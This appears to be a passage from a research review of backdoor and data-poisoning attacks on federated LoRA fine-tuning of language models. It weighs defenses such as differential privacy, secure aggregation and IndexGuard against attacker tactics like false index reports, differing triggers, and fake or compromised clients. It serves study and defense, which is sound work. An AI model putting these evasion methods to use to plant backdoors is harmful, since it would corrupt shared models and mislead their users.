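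A small early difference between filters could grow over many rounds. According to *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, updates from affected clients start to resemble clean ones after the shared model has learned the backdoor, so a filter that admits these clients early makes them harder to detect later. Excluding them from the start prevents this, and their updates should continue to stand out. The final ASR alone doesn't show how many honest clients the filter rejected, and *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* gives no detection rates.

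A direct test would be to run FreqFed with both uneven and identically distributed data in the federation used by Chen and colleagues. They varied the data split but report those results only for FedAvg and FedGraph.

### Noise that removes everything

A server can also weaken backdoors by adding random noise, without identifying attackers. With differential privacy, the server limits the size of each client's update and adds enough noise that the result depends very little on any single client. This was originally meant to protect clients' data, but the noise can also mask a malicious client's contribution.

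In Chen and colleagues' test, standard differential privacy reduced the ASR to 0% for all five triggers, but it also left the model producing meaningless strings of word fragments. A model in that state could not produce insults even if the backdoor remained, so the 0% ASR is not evidence that the noise removed the backdoor selectively.

The size of an adapter helps explain the damage. Random noise with standard deviation s in each of d numbers has a length of about s√d. Chen and colleagues' adapters have 16,777,216 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 4,096s. They report a noise setting of 2.8. If this is the usual multiple of the clipping limit M, the noise added to the sum of the updates has a length of about 11,500M, while the sum of ten clipped updates has a length of at most 10M.

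FLAME's weaker noise did too little to suppress the backdoor, leaving an average ASR of 65%. Chen and colleagues report no noise levels between these two, so it is unclear whether some amount of noise would have suppressed the backdoor and still left a usable model.

### Vetting clients whose updates are hidden

All the filters described so far require the server to see individual updates. This creates a privacy risk because updates can reveal training text. The malicious server in *When the Aggregator Cheats* exploits this leak. Secure aggregation removes the risk by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

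One common method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose three clients want to add the numbers 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If clients 1 and 2 agree on 57, clients 1 and 3 on 20, and clients 2 and 3 on 8, they send:

- Client 1: 3 + 57 + 20 = 80
- Client 2: 5 − 57 + 8 = −44
- Client 3: 4 − 20 − 8 = −24

The masked messages still sum to 12, but no single message reveals a client's number. Real systems use arithmetic in which large numbers wrap around, so that the masks hide the values completely. The server can no longer compute cosines between clients' updates or clip a long one, so the masks that protect honest clients' text also hide the attackers' updates.

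*IndexGuard* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, ICML 2026) tries to vet clients with very little information. After local training, each client sends the server the positions, but not the values, of the K adapter entries that changed most. The overlap between two clients is the number of positions they share, divided by K. With K = 4, for example, the lists {1, 4, 6, 9} and {1, 4, 6, 20} have an overlap of 0.75. The server clusters clients by overlap, excludes minority clusters that are suspiciously cohesive, and runs secure aggregation on the remaining clients.

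Like FedGraph, the method assumes that attackers who share a backdoor are unusually alike. It tracks positions in the factors, but different factors can give the same product. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on all clients starting each round from the same factors, so that position 6 is the same entry for every client.

The standard test of IndexGuard has 30 clients, six of them malicious, and each attacker poisons 5% of its data. On news classification and film-review sentiment, IndexGuard classified between 98.2% and 100% of clients correctly, depending on the trigger. Flagging nobody would score 80%, because 24 of the 30 clients are honest. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a random malicious client gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. The AUC was between 0.982 and 1, while random guessing would give 0.5.

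Detection remained good across BERT, RoBERTa, three Llama models and several variants of LoRA. With 100 clients and the same attacker share, accuracy was between 95.4% and 98.6%. IndexGuard added less than 0.3% to the duration of a round.

In a 30-round test, the attack success rate rose to nearly 100% without a defense but stayed low with IndexGuard. The defense reduced ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 89.5% for BERT on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% for Llama-2-7B on news. Dogani and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the excluded clients' data, most of which was clean.

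Attackers' updates can overlap with each other only slightly more than honest clients' updates do. In one published example with nine attackers among 30 clients, the average overlap was about 0.33 between two attackers, 0.29 between two honest clients, and 0.24 between an attacker and an honest client. Under the paper's stated rule, the server flags a minority cluster if its average overlap exceeds the median across clusters by at least 0.05. With these two clusters, the median is about 0.31, so the attackers exceed it by only about 0.02 and would not be flagged. The paper reports 100% accuracy for this kind of attack in its standard test, so the tests may have used a different margin or rule.

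Attackers who used different triggers no longer formed one group. A modified version of IndexGuard reached accuracies between 90% and 100%, and AUCs between 0.83 and 1. Using different triggers also made the attack less effective. Three attackers among ten reached an ASR of about 99% within nine rounds with a shared trigger, but 33% after ten rounds when each used its own. As printed, the modified rule always excludes at least one cluster, so it would exclude honest clients every round even if there were no attackers.

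A more serious weakness is that the server has to trust the lists. In one test, clients trained on poisoned data but reported partly false lists. When these reports looked most honest, detection accuracy fell to between 71% and 78%, and the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.69. If six of the 30 clients were malicious, as in the standard test, flagging nobody would have been more accurate, at 80%.

Dogani and colleagues argue that concealment weakens these attackers' backdoors. Without a defense, the attack success rate after ten rounds was 55% to 63% for the attackers who were hardest to detect and 82% for those who were easiest. But changing the reported list does not change the adapter, so it is unclear why false reports would weaken the backdoor.

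The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client show that its list matches its hidden update without revealing the update. A prototype took about 4 seconds to create a proof and less than 1 second to check it, but it handles only 32 private numbers. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million. Even a full-scale proof would show only that the list is accurate, and the server would still have to infer from the overlaps whether the client had trained on poisoned data.

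## How the simulated attackers compare with real federations

The attack and detection rates reported so far depend on how many clients the attacker controls and how often the server selects them. Researchers set both numbers in their simulations, whereas a real attacker has to break into clients or create fake ones. A few dishonest institutions could match some of the simulated attackers, but in a federation of millions of phones, controlling the share of clients that most simulated attackers have would be very expensive.

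### What the simulations grant the attacker

| Study | Clients | Selected per round | Malicious clients | Attack window | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Up to 4 | Every round | Data and size of the update |
| Vuillod and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 5 | 30 or 200 rounds | Data; in some attacks also the update |
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 1 of the 30 selected | Every round | Data and update |
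| *Neurotoxin*, word prediction | 8,000 | 10 | 1 of the 10 selected | 40 to 100 rounds | Data and update |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 83,293 | 100 | 1 selected client | 1 round | Data and update |

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the four attackers send 40% of the updates in every round. Vuillod and colleagues' attackers have to wait for the server to pick them. A round contains no attacker if all five malicious clients are among the 90 that the server leaves out, which has a probability of

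(90/100) · (89/99) · (88/98) · (87/97) · (86/96) ≈ 0.58

About 42% of rounds include at least one attacker, and about 8% include two or more. Over many rounds, the attackers send 5% of the updates.

The attacker in *Neurotoxin* is stronger than one malicious client per round in a federation of 8,000 suggests, because the experiment guarantees that client's selection. If the server picked clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 800 of them to average one of the ten selected each round, and about 35% of rounds would still contain no attacker. By the same calculation, the attacker in Sun and colleagues' main experiment would need about 113 clients.

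Selecting clients at random sometimes helps the attacker. If Chen and colleagues' server selected only five of its ten clients each round, the four malicious clients would make up a majority of those selected in about 26% of rounds. Filters that keep the largest group of similar clients could then keep the malicious clients.

At least one such unlucky draw becomes likely over a long training run. *FedVal* (2023) points out that if a single round contains too many attackers with probability p, the probability of this happening at least once in x rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ˣ. Suppose 10% of all clients are malicious and the server selects 30 per round. Nine or more attackers appear in only about 0.2% of rounds, but the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is 87%. A defense that could tolerate 12 attackers among the 30 would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing at least once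 in 1,000 rounds.

### Phones and institutions

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make the most influential criticism of these assumptions in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They distinguish two kinds of federation. In a cross-device federation, thousands to billions of phones or similar devices belong to the system, and the server selects a small fraction of them each round. In a cross-silo federation, between two and about 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, take part in every round.

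Vuillod and colleagues' federation has as many clients as a large cross-silo federation, but its server selects only a tenth of them, as in a cross-device one, so it doesn't fit either type well.

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three deployed systems. Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Only Gboard's task is language modeling in the usual sense, and none of the three involves organizations fine-tuning a large language model with LoRA. Jiang and colleagues write that numerous studies have addressed the feasibility of that kind of federation "from an academic perspective." Chen and colleagues expect federations of large language models to have a few dozen to a few hundred institutional clients, but their attack experiments use ten.

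The attack results discussed here all come from simulations, so they cannot show whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a working federation. A lack of reported incidents would not prove that no one has, because the operator may never notice a successful backdoor and outsiders cannot easily check. Shejwalkar and colleagues say they ran their own tests on public datasets because the datasets in real federations are proprietary.

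### The cost of controlling many devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most about 0.1% of the clients in a cross-device federation. Manipulating the updates requires breaking into the device, so they put this limit lower, at about 0.01%. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised.

The paper's main argument is cost. Gboard had around a billion installations, so an attacker controlling 25% of its clients would need 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per device, these would cost $2.5 million before the attacker had modified any of them. The attacker would also have to avoid antivirus software and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. A team able to do this could make money more directly, for instance through bank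 fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server as well.

The limits are informed estimates, not counts of compromised devices. They come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the systems. Still, the limits would have to be wrong by a large factor for the simulated shares to be easy for an attacker to reach, since Vuillod and colleagues' 5% is 50 times the higher limit.

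When attackers make up a small share of clients, they also take part in few rounds. If the server selects 50 clients per round, at least one attacker takes part in about 5% of rounds at a share of 0.1%, and in about 0.5% at 0.01%. Vuillod and colleagues' 200-round attack contains about 100 malicious updates on average. Collecting that many would take about 2,000 rounds at a share of 0.1% and 20,000 at 0.01%, and each update would have a weight of 1/50 instead of 1/10. Honest clients would have many rounds in between to weaken the backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues' findings about long attacks on low-rank adapters are therefore weak evidence about a phone federation with so few attackers.

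### Small shares and backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, so their results apply less well to backdoors than the cost argument does. With norm clipping and realistic shares of malicious clients, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point on three classification tasks. Plain averaging also withstood data poisoning fairly well. On handwritten characters, for example, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients were malicious.

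According to the paper's appendix, simply mislabeling data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defenses, whereas untargeted mislabeling has no effect even without a defense.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, eight malicious clients were enough to plant a backdoor. They made up just under 0.01% of the federation, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed for attackers who manipulate updates. With 100 clients selected per round, at least one of the eight takes part in only about 1% of rounds. But model replacement needs only one of them to be selected, and the chance of that happening within 100 rounds is about 62%.

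For data poisoning alone, the paper gives the number of clients needed as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,080, in another. Both figures are well above 0.1% of the federation, or 83 clients. On this task, an attacker within the proposed limits could plant a backdoor by manipulating the update, but probably not by poisoning data alone.

This result has limited implications for adapters because the attacker multiplied its update by 100. Norm clipping would prevent that, and Chen and colleagues' shared LoRA model collapsed when the attackers only doubled their updates. A server that clips updates therefore removes most of this attack's advantage. But Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice, and secure aggregation keeps a server from clipping individual updates itself.

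### Creating clients instead of breaking into them

The main reply to the argument that these attacks are too expensive is that an attacker can create fake clients. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that breaking into a large fraction of real clients is unaffordable, but points out that fake ones are much cheaper because an attacker can run many simulated phones on one computer.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of compromising real clients with the cost of adding fake ones in a federation of 1,000 clients. It assumes that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that 1% of such devices have the targeted app and real data. Compromising 100 real clients then means buying control of 10,000 devices for $10,000. Adding 112 fake clients, which also gives the attacker about a tenth of the federation, costs $112.

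Fake clients did less damage because the attacker had no real data to guide their updates. A small amount of real data made up for most of this. In an untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the server took the median of each parameter across client updates, and a fifth of the clients were malicious.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
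| 249 fake and 1 compromised | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

In the mixed attack, the attacker used images from the one compromised client to generate artificial data for the fake clients. Missing data might be even less of an obstacle when attacking a language model, since public text is plentiful. *DarkFed* (2024) uses fake clients to plant backdoors, and describes existing backdoor attacks as impractical when attackers make up 1% of clients or less. It trains the fake clients on a substitute dataset and reports results comparable to those of attacks that use real task data.

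Whether fake clients are a realistic threat depends on how the federation admits members. Mozaffari and colleagues say that attackers cannot add large numbers of them to well-protected systems such as Gboard or Siri, but that applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. An attacker would also need about 111 million fake clients to make up a tenth of a federation with a billion real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning.

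In a LoRA federation, an attacker could train one malicious adapter and send it from every fake client. This would save computing power, but it would produce the unusually similar updates that FedGraph and IndexGuard check for.

Later studies have not settled on a common range for the share of malicious clients. *BadSampler* (2024) uses Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits in its tests and calls earlier assumptions unrealistic. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds 240 fake clients to 1,200 real ones, while *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%, including in a federation of 10,000 devices. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) found that its method improved attacks less in a cross-device federation, even when 10% of clients were malicious, and attributed this to rounds in which the server did not select the malicious clients.

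### One compromised institution

In a federation of five hospitals, one malicious hospital makes up 20% of the clients and takes part in every round. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) uses this share for its attacks and calls it "practical in current deployments," giving collaborating hospitals as an example. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, consider manipulated updates from institutions unlikely. An outsider would need lasting access to a professionally maintained system, and a dishonest member would risk a breach of contract or criminal charges.

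The two papers differ on how likely an institution is to turn malicious. If one does, its influence depends on the size of the federation. A single member makes up 3.3% of a federation of 30 and 0.5% of a federation of 200. To match the 40% share in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, an attacker would need to control two of five members or 12 of 30.

FedAvg weights each client's update by the number of examples that client has. If one of ten hospitals has four times as many examples as each of the others, its update makes up 4/13, or about 31%, of the average. The closest LoRA experiment is Biswas and colleagues' network, where the attacker had a quarter of the weight at each neighbor and attack success rates averaged 48% to 63%.

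Contracts do little to prevent contaminated data, because an honest member may train on it unknowingly. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organizations that collect data from their users, some of whom supply poisoned examples. Untargeted attacks had no effect, whether the malicious users were spread evenly across the organizations or concentrated in a few.

Backdoors need much less poisoned data, and the paper's assumptions could allow that amount because each malicious user can contribute up to 100 times as much data as an average user. If one user in 1,000 did this, the poison ratio would be 100/1,099, or about 9%, close to the 10% at which ASRs exceeded 90% in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*. If the organizations instead limited every user to the average amount, the ratio would be 0.1%. Limiting each user's data could therefore matter more here than filtering the organizations' adapters.

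### Which attack rates apply where

The table matches each kind of federation with the closest published results.

| Federation and attacker | Closest result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| About ten institutions, one malicious | ASR from under 1% to about 10% with LoRA | The lower figure comes from an honest client with contaminated text |
| Five to ten institutions, two in five malicious | ASR over 60% with LoRA | One of the two studies again used honest clients with contaminated text |
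| Dozens or hundreds of institutions, one malicious | No comparable test on a LoRA language model | Smaller share than in the LoRA experiments described here |
| Institutions that all hold contaminated text | ASR usually above 90% with LoRA | Real contamination may be rarer or less even than 10% at every client |
| Many phones, about 0.01% compromised | Word-prediction backdoor works about half the time | Full-parameter training, enlarged updates and no norm clipping |
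| Open federation, several percent fake clients | Vuillod and colleagues' ASRs and lifespans at 5% | Image classification, with real data at every malicious client |
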